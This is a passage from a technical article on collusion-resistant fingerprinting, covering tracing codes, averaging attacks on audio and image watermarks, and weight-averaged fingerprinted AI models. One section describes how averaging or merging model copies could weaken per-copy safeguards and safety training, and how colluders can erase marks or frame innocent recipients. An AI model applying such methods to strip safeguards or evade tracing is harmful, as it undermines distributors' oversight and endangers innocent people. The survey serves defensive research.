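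In simulations with these numbers, the distributor disconnected all 25 colluders within 95,000 positions, whether they interleaved their copies or rebroadcast one member's copy until that person lost access and then moved on to the next. With the ordinary code, the second strategy would have exposed only one of them. Smaller coalitions lose access sooner, so the distributor would find five colluders in about a fifth of the time. A variant of the scheme works without any estimate of the coalition's size.

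Pirates can delay their broadcast so that the distributor reacts late. In the scheme by Laarhoven and colleagues, when the distributor disconnects a user, it ignores the segments already sent, since that user may have contributed to them. With a delay of eight segments, this adds at most 200 positions for 25 colluders. The older methods cannot tolerate any delay, because they need each result before marking the next segment.

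Even so, at seven bits a minute, dynamic tracing with 95,000 positions takes more than nine days of continuous video. That may be acceptable for a subscription channel, but a football match is far too short for the distributor to find 25 colluders.

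## Averaging marks in images, sound and other signals

The codes described so far are designed for coalitions that write one symbol at each marked position. Members can also average their copies of a picture or recording, because every pixel and sound sample is a number. They don't have to find the marks first, and the result is usually closer to the original than any of their copies, since the marks partly cancel. Jiang, Wen and Cheng (2025), in *On Anti-collusion Codes for Averaging Attack in Multimedia Fingerprinting*, add that equal averaging is the fairest choice for the colluders, because nobody takes a greater risk than anyone else.

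### Finding a mark by correlation

A spread-spectrum mark is a long pattern of small positive and negative numbers, one for each of N values in the work. These values can be pixels or sound samples, but are often the strengths of different frequencies. The distributor generates a different pattern for each recipient and adds it to that recipient's copy.

The distributor looks for a pattern in a suspect copy by correlation, which means multiplying each value in the copy by the matching value in the pattern and averaging the products. If the pattern consists of +1s and −1s and is present in the copy, it adds 1 to the average, because each of its values multiplied by itself is 1. The picture or sound contributes products with random signs, which mostly cancel.

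Kirovski and colleagues give typical figures for audio, where the recording's values have a standard deviation A of between 5 and 15 and the mark changes each value by 1. For a pattern of N values, the error in the correlation is then about A/√N. If A is 10, the error is 1 for a pattern of 100 values, as large as the correlation the distributor is looking for. With 10,000 values it falls to 0.1, and a threshold of 0.5 is five standard deviations from both 0 and 1. A distributor who has kept the original can subtract it first, which removes this source of error.

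### One pattern in an average of K copies

Suppose two colluders average their copies, and the distributor subtracts the original. This example uses patterns of only eight values:

| | Pattern | Correlation with the average |
|---|---|---|
| Colluder A | +1 +1 +1 +1 −1 −1 −1 −1 | 0.5 |
| Colluder B | +1 +1 −1 −1 +1 +1 −1 −1 | 0.5 |
| Innocent recipient | +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 +1 −1 | 0 |
| Average of A and B | +1 +1 0 0 0 0 −1 −1 | |

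Half the values have cancelled, but both colluders' patterns are still there at half strength. In general, averaging K copies gives

original + (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K)/K,

where w₁ to w_K are the colluders' patterns. Each pattern is left with 1/K of its strength.

The combined pattern becomes weaker too, but more slowly. Long random patterns are nearly perpendicular, so by Pythagoras's theorem the sum of K of them is √K times as long as one. Dividing by K leaves a combined pattern 1/√K times as long as one. The cosine of the angle between two patterns measures how closely their directions agree, from 1 for the same direction to 0 for perpendicular ones. For one colluder's pattern and the combined pattern, it is

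(1/K) ÷ (1/√K) = 1/√K.

When ten colluders average their copies, each pattern keeps only 10% of its strength, but its cosine similarity with the combined pattern is 0.32. With 100 colluders, the strength falls to 1% and the cosine similarity to 0.10.

If the distributor can recover the combined pattern perfectly, only its direction matters. The cosine between an innocent recipient's pattern and the combined pattern varies by about 1/√N, so a threshold of √(2 ln(n/ε)/N) keeps the risk of falsely accusing each of n recipients below ε/n. A typical colluder's cosine exceeds this threshold as long as K is less than N/(2 ln(n/ε)). With N = 1,000,000 and n/ε = 1,000,000, the limit is about 36,000 colluders.

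### Adding noise

The coalition can drastically reduce this number by adding random noise to its average. Averaging removes most of the distortion from the marks, so even with added noise about as strong as the original marks, the result stays about as close to the original as any one recipient's copy. With 190 copies, it would be only 0.3% further away.

Let each mark change every value by +1 or −1, and let the coalition add noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every value. The distributor subtracts the original, multiplies the remainder by a recipient's pattern, adds up the products and divides by √N. The scores are then as follows:

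- An innocent recipient's score averages 0, with a standard deviation of about 1.
- A colluder's score averages √N/K, with about the same spread.

As with Tardos scores, keeping each innocent person's risk below ε/n takes a threshold of √(2 ln(n/ε)). The average colluder falls below it once √N/K is less than √(2 ln(n/ε)), or

K > √(N / (2 ln(n/ε))).

For a million values and n/ε of a million, the logarithm is 13.8, and the limit is √(1,000,000/27.6), or about 190 copies. Without noise, the limit was the square of this, or about 36,000 copies.

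Tracing becomes less effective gradually as the coalition grows. With 190 colluders, the average colluder's score is right at the threshold, so about half of them would still exceed it by chance. The coalition would need roughly 430 copies for an even chance that nobody is caught, and about 1,000 to reduce the distributor's chance of catching anyone to 1%.

Solving the formula for the number of values gives N = 2K² ln(n/ε), so the number of values must grow as K², like the length of a Tardos code. A photograph or an AI model has millions of values to mark, although compression and other processing add more noise.

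### A limit for every scheme

No other choice of marks can make this growth fundamentally slower. Ergun, Kilian and Kumar (1999) proved in *A Note on the Limits of Collusion-Resistant Watermarks* that a coalition with on the order of √(N/ln N) copies can defeat any scheme in their model by averaging the copies and adding normally distributed noise. The coalition needs to know roughly how strong the marks are, but not how the distributor chose them. For a million values, √(N/ln N) is 269. The number of copies needed is this figure times a constant that depends on how much noise the coalition will tolerate and how effective the attack must be.

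Their proof replaces one colluder with an innocent recipient. Suppose the distributor's test often identifies recipient 1 as a colluder when recipients 1 to K collude. If recipients 2 to K + 1 collude instead, recipient 1 is innocent, but the average of the K copies barely changes. For a million values, 2,700 copies and noise as strong as the marks, the average changes by at most three-quarters of a standard deviation of the noise. The test cannot reliably distinguish the two cases, so it will sometimes wrongly identify recipient 1 in the second.

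More precisely, if a test catches colluders with more than a small probability, its chance of a false accusation must be at least some power of 1/N. This lower bound can still be very small for a real film or photograph. The theorem shows how resistance grows with the size of the work, but it does not give the exact number of copies needed to break a particular scheme.

The model replaces the marking assumption with a limit on how far the copies can be from the original. It treats the work as N real numbers, measures distortion by straight-line distance, and assumes that the coalition is a random group of recipients. Ergun and colleagues acknowledge that this distance is not always a good measure of quality, since two equally large changes to a recording may not be equally audible. In practice, the coalition also has to know which N numbers the distributor marked and how to turn the altered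 numbers back into a film or song.

Simple random marks come close to this limit. In *Resistance of Digital Watermarks to Collusive Attacks*, Kilian, Shamoon and colleagues (1998) proved that if the marks' values are normally distributed, a coalition needs at least on the order of √(N/ln n) copies to have a non-negligible chance of erasing any mark. Their proof assumes a specific statistical model of the work, whereas the attack by Ergun and colleagues works for any distribution of the work's values.

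### Codes made from shared patterns

Perpendicular patterns are the easiest to tell apart, but there can be only N of them if each pattern has N values. Allowing slight overlaps makes room for more. *Fingerprinting with Equiangular Tight Frames* (2011) compares a set of 1,456 nearly perpendicular patterns with a set of 195 perpendicular ones. In *Anti-collusion fingerprinting for multimedia*, Trappe, Wu and colleagues (2003) instead built every recipient's mark from a small set of shared patterns, adding or subtracting each one according to a codeword. They chose the codewords so that every coalition up to a planned size has a different set of positions where all its members have a 1. Only the patterns at those positions keep their full positive strength in the average, so they identify the whole coalition. *Multimedia Fingerprinting Forensics for Traitor Tracing*, a book by the same group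 (Liu, Trappe and colleagues, 2005), gives an example in which 16 patterns serve 20 recipients and identify up to three colluders. The number of patterns grows only as the square root of the number of recipients, so 112 patterns would be enough for 1,036 recipients and three colluders. In the group's image examples, the distributor read the codes correctly from averages of two and three copies, even after heavy JPEG compression.

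That method ignores patterns left at partial strength, though these also contain evidence. If the symbols are 0 and 1 and there are at most three colluders, a reading of 1/3 in the average means that exactly one of three colluders has a 1 at that position. Jiang and colleagues use such fractions to count the colluders, find one whose symbol explains a reading, subtract that person's share and repeat. Their method allows more codewords of the same length than earlier methods do. But it needs accurate readings and equal shares, and a coalition can prevent both by adding noise and giving its copies different weights.

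### Five neural audio watermarks

In many recent watermarking systems, one neural network adds the mark and another reads it back as a short string of bits, the payload, that identifies the recipient. Developers usually test whether the payload survives damage to a single copy, such as compression or filtering. *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five audio systems against people who pool their copies.

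Researchers took 300 ten-second speech recordings, embedded a different payload in each of several copies of every recording, and checked that each watermarking system could read every copy correctly. They then averaged the copies sample by sample and counted tracing as a failure if the payload read from the average belonged to none of the colluders. With only two copies, tracing failed in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials.

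| System | Bits in payload | Failures with two copies | Failures with eight copies | Successful framing with eight copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 16 | 99.0% | 100.0% | 43.6% |
| WavMark | 16 | 96.7% | 99.3% | 54.4% |
| TimbreWM | 10 | 87.7% | 92.0% | 92.3% |
| VoiceMark | 16 | 93.7% | 98.7% | 0.6% |
| WMCodec | 16 | 99.7% | 99.7% | 1.3% |

The averages still sounded much like the colluders' copies, according to two standard measures of speech quality. The systems' mean failure rate stayed above 96% even when the researchers shifted one of five copies by up to 50 milliseconds or compressed the copies before averaging.

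These rates are about what one would expect if the decoder took each bit from a random colluder, as in the interleaving attack. For the result to be colluder A's payload, every bit must either be the same in both copies or come from A. With random payloads, each bit meets this condition with probability 3/4, and all 16 do with probability (3/4)¹⁶ = 1%. The result therefore matches one of the two colluders' payloads 2% of the time, and tracing fails the other 98%. With ten bits, it fails 89% of the time.

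The decoders did not all follow this rule. TimbreWM always returned the bit that most of the eight copies had, but the resulting payload usually belonged to none of the colluders. The researchers also mixed pairs of copies whose payloads differed in only one bit. AudioSeal returned one of the two payloads in 299 of 300 trials. VoiceMark often returned neither when the copies had nearly equal weight, so it must have changed bits on which both copies agreed. This violates the marking assumption, so the security proof for the Boneh–Shaw code would not apply if the code were used in VoiceMark's payload.

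The study treated every possible payload as a different person, so a failure in it would not always mean a false accusation in practice. A distributor with 1,000 customers would use only 1.5% of the 65,536 payloads that 16 bits allow, so most wrong payloads would belong to nobody. With TimbreWM's ten bits, the same distributor would use nearly all 1,024 payloads, and most errors would point to an innocent customer.

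The last column of the table shows deliberate attempts to frame an outsider. The attackers knew the coalition's payloads and weighted the copies to produce the outsider's payload. This worked well on the three systems whose decoders respond fairly predictably to each bit. However, the researchers tried only the ten outsiders who looked easiest to frame in each trial, so the rates would probably be lower for a victim chosen in advance.

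The distributor can refuse to name anyone when the decoder's confidence is low, which protects innocent people but lets the colluders escape. Liu, Li and colleagues set a confidence threshold that accepted about 95% of genuine single copies. It rejected every eight-copy average from AudioSeal, WavMark and TimbreWM, 78% of those from VoiceMark and 88% of those from WMCodec. Successful framing fell to at most 4.4%, though the attackers had not tried to evade the check.

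### VectorMark

Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard (2026), in *Beyond Bit Matching*, describe an image watermark called VectorMark that identifies each recipient by a direction instead of a string of bits. VectorMark computes this direction, a list of 1,024 numbers, by expanding a 100-bit identity with a random code and rotating the result. Any two recipients' directions are nearly perpendicular.

A neural network encodes the direction as a faint pattern and adds it to the image, mostly in textured areas where people are less likely to notice it. A second network reads a direction back from a suspect image. The tracer subtracts the second network's average output for unmarked images from this reading, computes the cosine between the result and every registered direction, and names everyone whose cosine is above a threshold. With a million recipients and a 1% chance of accusing at least one innocent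 person, the threshold is 0.174.

The 1/√K rule applies only if averaging marked images has the same effect as averaging the directions, which a neural network does not guarantee. Nurlanov and colleagues therefore also trained the networks on averages of marked images, so that each average would resemble an image marked with the combined direction. With ten colluders, the rule gives a cosine of 0.316, and in their tests it averaged 0.285.

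They tested the finished system on 2,000 images with registries of up to a million random identities. These are the results for the largest registries:

| Colluders | Average share of colluders named | All colluders named and nobody else | Any innocent person named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| 15 | 93.6% | 52.1% | 1.1% |
| 20 | 68.5% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

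The third column falls sharply because missing even one colluder counts as a failure. Tracing does not have to identify the whole coalition, though. With 20 colluders, VectorMark identifies about 14 of them on average, and in 99% of cases it accuses no innocent person. For 1,024 values, the formula for perfect recovery, N/(2 ln(n/ε)), gives a limit of about 28 colluders.

Older spread-spectrum methods also retained some evidence after averaging. One found all five colluders in 94.5% of trials, though in an easier test that did not search a full registry. It failed completely when the researchers rotated, cropped or otherwise reshaped a single marked image, while VectorMark found the mark in 98.5% of those altered images.

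### Why averaging ruins one decoder and not the other

The audio systems must recover one exact payload, so a single wrong bit identifies the wrong person or no one. When two copies are averaged, their payloads conflict at about half the bits, and the decoder must choose a value for each. VectorMark adds up the evidence from all 1,024 values before deciding. Values where the colluders' marks cancel add little to the score, so most of it comes from values where the marks agree.

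Nurlanov and colleagues tested how much this matters by scoring the same VectorMark outputs in two ways. When they kept the full values, they recovered exactly the right group of ten colluders in 97.4% of trials. When they rounded every value to one of two symbols and counted matches, the rate fell to 62.4%. With 15 colluders, it fell from 52.8% to zero. Rounding discards the difference between a narrow majority and a unanimous one, which for a large coalition reduces each colluder's cosine by about 20%. For ten colluders on ChunkySeal, a 1,024-bit watermark designed for reading bits, the rate was 44.1% with the full values and 0.2% after rounding.

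Rounding alone does not explain the audio results. Suppose two people collude and the decoder decides each disputed bit by coin toss, so that each colluder matches the result at 75% of positions on average. With 1,024 bits, a colluder averages 768 matches and an innocent person 512, a difference of 16 standard deviations. With 16 bits, the averages are 12 and eight, but about 4% of innocent people will have at least 12 matches by chance, or about 38 in every 1,000. Counting matches instead of looking for an exact payload would therefore not reliably identify colluders in a 16-bit system.

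Shorter versions of VectorMark fail in the same way. In brief training runs, a version with 100 values found all five colluders in 0.8% of trials, even though it used cosines. With 256 values the rate was 98.5%, but it dropped to 0.7% for ten colluders. The version with 1,024 values found all ten every time. None of the nine older bit-based systems tested in the same paper ever found all five colluders, but that comparison is less informative because most of them carried only 30 to 100 bits.

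### Attacks on the directions

Colluders can do more damage to VectorMark than averaging alone does by estimating the marks from the differences between their copies and subtracting that estimate from the average. Nurlanov and colleagues tried this with ten copies, estimating the marks separately in each small patch of the image. At a quarter of full strength, the attack reduced exact recovery from 97.9% to 70.4%. Recovery fell to 8.3% at half strength and to zero at full strength.

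The stronger attacks also damaged the image. Engineers often measure this damage by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, in decibels, where a higher number means a closer match to the original. The ratio fell from 41 for the plain average to 34 at half strength and 29 at full strength. Passing an average of five copies through the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 also erased every colluder's mark, but left the ratio at only 25.5.

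An attacker with access to the marking network and an innocent person's direction can frame that person as well as erase the evidence. In a separate test, Nurlanov and colleagues averaged five marked copies and then embedded an innocent recipient's direction in the result. In all 1,000 images, the tracer named that person and none of the real colluders, and the images remained at about 37 decibels. The researchers advise distributors to restrict access to the marking network and the recipients' directions, and to look for independent evidence before accusing anyone.

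## What weight averaging does to the marks in AI models

Colluders can average AI models much as they average pictures, by replacing every weight with its mean over their copies. The result is one model, no larger or slower than any of the copies. *BlackCATT* points out that the attack needs no training data and little computing power.

An averaged model is less obviously usable than an averaged image. A pixel halfway between two shades is an intermediate shade, but a weight's effect depends on the weights around it, so averaging two models might produce nonsense.

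### Why the averaged model still works

Training adjusts a model's weights to lower its loss, a number that measures how badly the model does its task. The loss is like the height of a landscape in which each point is a setting of the weights. Models fine-tuned separately from the same trained model usually end up in the same basin, and the loss stays low along the straight line between them. Researchers call this linear mode connectivity. The average of two such models is the midpoint of that line, so its loss is usually low too.

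Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Model soups*, fine-tuned the image model CLIP 72 times, with randomly chosen training settings, to recognize objects in ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs. The best of the 72 models was right 80.4% of the time. A plain average of the weights of all 72, including the poor ones, was right 80.0% of the time, and on five test sets of less familiar images it scored 51%, compared with 48% for the best single model. Adding models to the average one at a time, and keeping only those that helped, raised the ImageNet figure to 81.0%.

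An average of several models can perform better than any of them because of the shape of the loss basin. Near the bottom, loss grows roughly as the square of the distance from the lowest point. Suppose a single weight has a best value of 0 and its loss is its square. Copies with this weight at 1 and 3 have losses of 1 and 9, or 5 on average, but their midpoint, 2, has a loss of only 4. If the copies lie on opposite sides of the lowest point, the midpoint can have a lower loss than either copy.

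The same holds for language models. In *Trajectory Soup*, Huang, Tian and colleagues (2026) started five training runs from one saved model, varying details such as the data order or the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment. They kept only runs whose training loss stayed within 1% of the original run's. The runs moved in clearly different directions, but blending two of them gave a lower loss on held-out data than either had alone. In their analysis, averaging N independent runs divides the loss due to the runs' individual differences by N. A fingerprint is also an individual difference, so colluders who average it away may improve the model slightly.

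Averaging depends on the shared starting point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that fine-tuning moves the weights only a short way, whereas training from different random starts leads to disconnected regions. Separately trained models may also use different units for the same function. The unit that detects edges might be the seventh in one model and the twelfth in another, so averaging would mix it with an unrelated one. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that merging models from different bases requires aligning their units first.

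Even models fine-tuned from the same starting weights may not merge well. Wortsman and colleagues warn that a high learning rate can move a model into a different loss basin, and *Task Vector Descent* (2026) cautions that theory does not guarantee a safe merge for arbitrary fine-tuned models.

Fingerprinted copies are usually an easy case for averaging, however, because the distributor wants them to behave identically and changes as little as possible. *Robust Retraining-free GAN Fingerprinting via Personalized Normalization* (2023) describes a scheme for marking image generators in which the copies differ only in one kind of layer. Mixing two copies in any proportion left image quality about the same. One exception is the scheme in *Secure and Efficient Watermarking for Latent Diffusion Models in Model Distribution Scenarios* (2025), where one component depends on the recipient's watermark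 signal. Averaging two recipients' weights made the images much worse.

### Bits that agree and bits that differ

In many image generators, a large network called a U-Net produces a compressed version of the picture, and a decoder turns that into pixels. *The Stable Signature* (2023) fine-tunes the decoder so that every picture it makes contains the recipient's 48-bit fingerprint, which a separate network, the extractor, can read back. When the researchers averaged two recipients' models, the extractor read the correct value for bits that were the same in both fingerprints and a random value for bits that differed. The marking assumption therefore held, which surprised the researchers because they had not designed the scheme to satisfy it. They found the same pattern when colluders combined images instead of models.

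Feng, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *AquaLoRA*, put numbers on this for a mark in the U-Net. They chose the U-Net because anyone who has the model's files can replace a marked decoder with a clean one. They merged two models in equal parts and averaged the values that the extractor returned for each combination of bits:

| | Second copy has 0 | Second copy has 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First copy has 0 | 0.04 | 0.53 |
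| First copy has 1 | 0.47 | 0.97 |

After merging, the extractor misread 4% of the bits where both copies had a 0 and 3% where both had a 1. It misreads about 4% of the bits in an unmerged copy, so merging did no visible harm to the bits on which the copies agreed. Where the copies differed, the extractor returned 0 and 1 about equally often.

This result follows from how AquaLoRA builds its marks. Every recipient's copy gets the same small addition to its weights, except for a list of scaling factors that depends on the fingerprint. Each bit of the fingerprint has its own pattern, which the distributor adds to the scaling factors only if the bit is 1. The weights change in direct proportion to the factors. Averaging two copies therefore produces exactly the weights of a copy in which the bits they share are unchanged and the pattern for each bit where they differ is present at half strength.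 The extractor has learned to distinguish present patterns from absent ones, and a half-strength pattern lies midway between the two.

If K colluders average their copies and z of them have a 1 at some position, the pattern there has z/K of its full strength. An extractor with a threshold of one half therefore returns the bit that most of the colluders have.

### Two to 20 copies

Fei, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient, Robust, and Anti-Collusion Fingerprinting of Image Diffusion Models*, measured how averaging affects four existing schemes on the image generator Stable Diffusion 2. They tested AquaLoRA, Stable Signature, the 2023 scheme for image generators (which they adapted to the decoder), and WOUAF, which adjusts the decoder's weights according to the fingerprint. Each recipient had a random fingerprint.

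For the three schemes that mark the decoder, an average of two copies matched each owner's fingerprint at 75% to 77% of the bits, compared with about 99% or more for a single copy. Averaging barely changed image quality, as measured by the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is lower for better generators. The distance started at about 24 and changed by less than 0.3, and for two of the three schemes it fell.

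AquaLoRA did worse on both measures. The averaged model matched each owner's mark at about 71% of the bits, and the distance rose from 24.9 to 27.8. The lower match is unsurprising, since AquaLoRA's extractor read only 95% of the bits correctly from a single copy in these tests. If it still reads 95% of the shared bits correctly and half of those that differ between the copies, the expected match is about 73%.

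The match with each colluder fell steadily as the number of copies grew. The last two columns of the table show what simple calculations predict if the extractor returns the majority bit, or if it takes each bit from a random colluder, as in the interleaving attack. Those two columns do not come from Fei and colleagues.

| Copies averaged | 2023 scheme | Stable Signature | WOUAF | Majority vote (calculated) | Interleaving (calculated) |
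|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 76% | 75% | 76% | 75% | 75% |
| 3 | 76% | 72% | 74% | 75% | 67% |
| 5 | 69% | 67% | 69% | 69% | 60% |
| 10 | 64% | 62% | 61% | 62% | 55% |
| 20 | 57% | 56% | 58% | 59% | 53% |

Averaging did not noticeably reduce image quality. Images from models made by averaging three to 20 copies measured 30 to 31 decibels against those of the unmarked model, about the same as images from a single marked copy.

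The majority-vote figures come from the formula

1/2 + C(K − 1, ⌊(K − 1)/2⌋)/2^K,

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. Everyone's bit matches the majority half the time by chance. A colluder's bit matches more often because it sometimes decides the vote. With three copies, the other two colluders have different bits half the time, and then the third settles the matter. The third colluder's bit therefore matches with probability 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 75%. With an even number of copies, a coin toss breaks ties, which is why two copies give the same 75% as three.

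For three or more copies, the measurements are close to what a majority vote would give and well above what interleaving would give. Each of these figures seems to rest on one coalition and one reading of its fingerprint, because each corresponds to a whole number of matching bits in a single coalition. For instance, the 56.04% that Fei and colleagues give for 20 copies of Stable Signature is 538 matches out of 20 × 48 = 960. Differences of a point or two could therefore easily be chance.

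With 20 copies, though, the match is below the prediction for all three schemes, and narrow splits are a likely reason. At about a third of the positions, the copies split 11 to 9, which leaves the pattern at 45% or 55% of its strength, too close to the middle for an imperfect extractor to read reliably. If the extractor guessed at random at all these positions, the predicted match would fall from 59% to 57%, about what Fei and colleagues measured.

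Colluders gain nothing from favoring one copy. When Fei and colleagues averaged two copies in different proportions, the higher of the two match rates was lowest, at about 75%, when the proportions were equal.

### Evidence that nearest match misses

Such a model is usually traced by reading the 48 bits from one of its pictures and finding the recipient whose fingerprint is closest. Fei and colleagues require at least 41 matching bits. With single copies of their own scheme, this method almost always identified the right recipient among 10,000. After averaging, it rarely identifies anyone. With two colluders, each one's fingerprint matches 36 bits on average, and under the majority-vote model each has a 6% chance of reaching 41.

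Lowering the threshold catches more colluders but soon catches innocent people too. At a threshold that gave one false match in 10,000, the four existing schemes confirmed a colluder's fingerprint in only 41% to 53% of cases. The majority-vote model predicts similar rates, with an innocent recipient matching at least 37 bits about once in 9,000 times and each of two colluders doing so 44% of the time.

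Colluders in larger coalitions are even harder to distinguish from innocent recipients. With ten copies, the average colluder matches about 30 bits, and about 560 of 10,000 innocent recipients would match at least as many by chance. Someone who looks only for the closest fingerprint would probably accuse an innocent recipient.

The averaged model still contains good evidence against the colluders. Two random 48-bit fingerprints agree at about 24 positions, and averaging preserves those bits. Apart from reading errors, both colluders match all 24, while an innocent recipient has about a 1 in 17 million chance of doing so. Nearest match obscures this evidence because it gives the 24 random bits, where the fingerprints differ, as much weight as the 24 reliable ones.

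A tracer would have to know which bits are reliable to use the difference. If the disputed bits change from one picture to the next, the tracer could identify them by generating many pictures. The averages that Feng and colleagues published do not show whether these bits change. A value of 0.47 could mean that each disputed bit keeps changing, or that about half of them are stuck at 0 and the rest at 1, in which case more pictures would not help.

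Looking for unanimous bits works only for small coalitions. Ten random fingerprints all agree at fewer than one position in 500, so a 48-bit fingerprint will usually have no unanimous bits. A tracing code can instead use each colluder's slight tendency to agree with the majority, added up over many positions. When 20 copies are combined by majority vote, a colluder's fingerprint matches the result 8.8 percentage points more often than an innocent recipient's does, compared with 2.5 points for interleaving. For K copies, this lead shrinks as 1/√K under a majority vote and as 1/K under interleaving. Plain averaging is therefore a much weaker attack than interleaving, which sets the length of the best codes, but a coalition does not have to use averaging.

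*The Stable Signature* and the 2023 paper on image generators suggest tracing codes as the remedy. Fei and colleagues doubt that existing model fingerprints hold enough bits for such a code. They also object that a code only identifies colluders after they have made their model, and they propose copies that stop working when averaged. Some other kinds of mark respond less predictably to averaging. In *BlackCATT*'s tests on image classifiers, averaging two copies preserved their accuracy but drastically weakened their responses to triggers.

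### Protections that differ between copies

Distributors also make copies different so that an attack developed on one will fail on another. Averaging could undermine this in two ways. Colluders might obtain a model for their own use in which each copy's protection is too weak to matter. They might also use the average as a stand-in for the original model and look for attacks that exploit what all the copies share.

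As of December 2026, no published study appears to have measured either effect. No study seems to have given copies of a model different safeguards, averaged their weights and tested what was left.

The closest experiments involve collusion without averaging. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating Adversarial Attacks by Distributing Different Copies to Different Buyers*, gave each buyer's classifier its own attractors, artificial bumps and holes in its output that draw an attacker's search towards inputs that fool only that copy. In a test with traffic signs, 0.5% of the inputs that fooled one copy also fooled another, compared with 6.5% for models trained independently. They assumed that buyers could query their copies but could not read the weights, perhaps because secure hardware hides them, and so could not average them.

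Buyers can instead pool their copies and look for inputs that fool all of them. *Adaptive Attractors* found that the success rate of these inputs against another buyer's copy rose linearly with the number of copies pooled. With eight copies, the attractors already had a noticeably weaker pull on the search, and the inputs exploited the original model more. A new version, which varies the attractors' strength according to how close an input is to the boundary between two classes, held the success rate to about 15% even with many copies.

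Buyers who could read the weights would probably do better. Each copy adds the output of its own attractor network to the output of a shared classifier. If colluders averaged the outputs of K copies, the classifier would remain at full strength and each set of attractors would fall to about 1/K of its strength. The effect of averaging the attractor networks' weights is harder to predict, because a network's output does not change in proportion to its weights. A buyer might not need to collude, since anyone with the files could try to cut out the attractor network.

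Research on merging for other purposes gives some reason to expect that it would weaken a safeguard found in only one copy. *Forgetting of task-specific knowledge in model merging-based continual learning* (2025) found that knowledge unique to one of the merged models degraded rapidly, while shared knowledge held up. *Here's a Free Lunch* (2024) proposed cleaning a model that has a backdoor (a hidden behavior that a trigger sets off) by merging it with other models, on the hypothesis that they would dilute the backdoor.

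Experiments on unlearning, which makes a model forget something it has learned, suggest the opposite. *Targeted Forgetting of Image Subgroups in CLIP Models* (2025) merged three versions of CLIP that had forgotten ships, airplanes and cats respectively. The merged model had forgotten all three, but it was also worse at recognizing most other things. *ZJUKLAB at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025) merged two language models with complementary strengths at unlearning and achieved more balanced unlearning. Merging does not always combine removals this well, and *A Model Merging Approach for Continual MLLM Unlearning* (2026) models how separate requests to forget affect one another. These researchers chose methods meant to preserve the removals, while colluders would be trying to undo them.

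These findings are compatible if the outcome depends on what the safeguards do. Suppose the distributor makes every copy refuse the same dangerous request, but changes the weights differently in each. Averaging K copies reduces each change to 1/K of its strength, but all K changes push towards refusal, so together they may still be enough. If each copy refuses a different request, only one change supports each refusal, at 1/K of its strength. Attractors are more like the second case, because they are meant to make each copy fail in a different place.

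Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *Making Models Unmergeable via Scaling-Sensitive Loss Landscape* that users can merge a released model with others to get around its safety training. Merging only the distributor's own copies would not get around a safeguard stored in weights that are identical in every copy, because averaging leaves those weights unchanged. But using the same safeguard in every copy gives up the benefit of diversity.

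## Codes written into model weights

The image schemes carry only 48 bits because the tracer has to read the whole fingerprint from a single picture. A tracer who has the suspect model's file can instead read the weights, which have room for hundreds or thousands of bits. That is enough for a code that resists a small coalition.

### Training weights to spell a codeword

The distributor chooses a carrier, such as all the weights in one layer, and draws a secret random direction for each bit of the codeword. A direction is a list of numbers, one for each weight in the carrier. To read a bit, the tracer multiplies each weight by the matching number in that bit's direction and adds up the products. This sum is called the projection of the weights onto the direction. The bit is 1 if the projection is positive and 0 if it is negative.

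Suppose the carrier has four weights, 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.2, and the direction is +0.5, −0.5, +0.5, −0.5. The projection is −0.2, so the tracer reads a 0. To store a 1, the distributor can raise the first and third weights by 0.2 and lower the other two by 0.2, which changes the projection to +0.2.

In practice, the distributor fine-tunes the model with an extra penalty in its loss. For each bit, *ZK-Trace* uses the penalty

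max(0, 1 − tz),

where z is the projection, and t is +1 if the bit should be 1 and −1 if it should be 0. The penalty disappears once the projection has the right sign and a size of at least 1. This margin protects the bit against small changes to the weights later. The loss still counts the model's errors on its ordinary task, so fine-tuning trades one against the other.

The embedding spreads each bit over the whole carrier. With the 4,800 weights that ZK-Trace uses, moving one projection by 1 requires changing each weight by only about 0.014. Random directions in 4,800 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so storing one bit hardly disturbs the others.

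The projection of averaged weights is the average of the copies' projections. If two copies both have a clear 1 at some position, so does their average. If one has a 1 and the other a 0, the projections largely cancel, and small differences in their magnitude determine the sign. An exact average therefore satisfies the marking assumption, as long as the distributor embedded every bit in every copy.

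### Bits needed and bits available

With the symmetric Tardos score, a code needs about π²c² ln(n/ε) bits to resist c colluders among n recipients with a total false-accusation probability of ε. For two colluders, 10,000 recipients and a probability of 0.001, this is 9.87 × 4 × 16.1, or roughly 640 bits. The 48-bit payload of the image schemes is less than a tenth of that.

A better code could not close the gap. The capacity for two colluders is a quarter of a bit per position, so even an ideal code for 10,000 recipients would need about 53 positions, before any allowance for error.

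Weights can hold much more. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021) reports results for a method that stored between 256 and 4,096 bits in each of three layers of a network. In the last of the three, the researchers could read back all 4,096 bits without error. The network's own error rate stayed between 7.6% and 8.8%, with no clear trend as the number of stored bits grew. By the formula above, 4,096 bits would be enough to resist collusion by five of 10,000 recipients.

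The first of the three layers filled up sooner. Under ZK-Trace's planning formula, if the tracer misreads a share q of the bits at random, the code has to be 1/(1 − 2q)² times as long to compensate. The last column of this table uses that formula to convert each payload into an equivalent number of error-free bits.

| Bits stored in the first layer | Bits misread | Equivalent error-free bits (calculated) |
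|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 0% | 1,200 |
| 2,048 | 5% | 1,660 |
| 2,400 | 15% | 1,170 |
| 4,096 | 23% | 1,180 |

Of these payloads, 2,048 bits is the most useful for tracing. Doubling it to 4,096 makes the code weaker, because the extra errors outweigh the benefit of the extra positions.

### A billion marked weights

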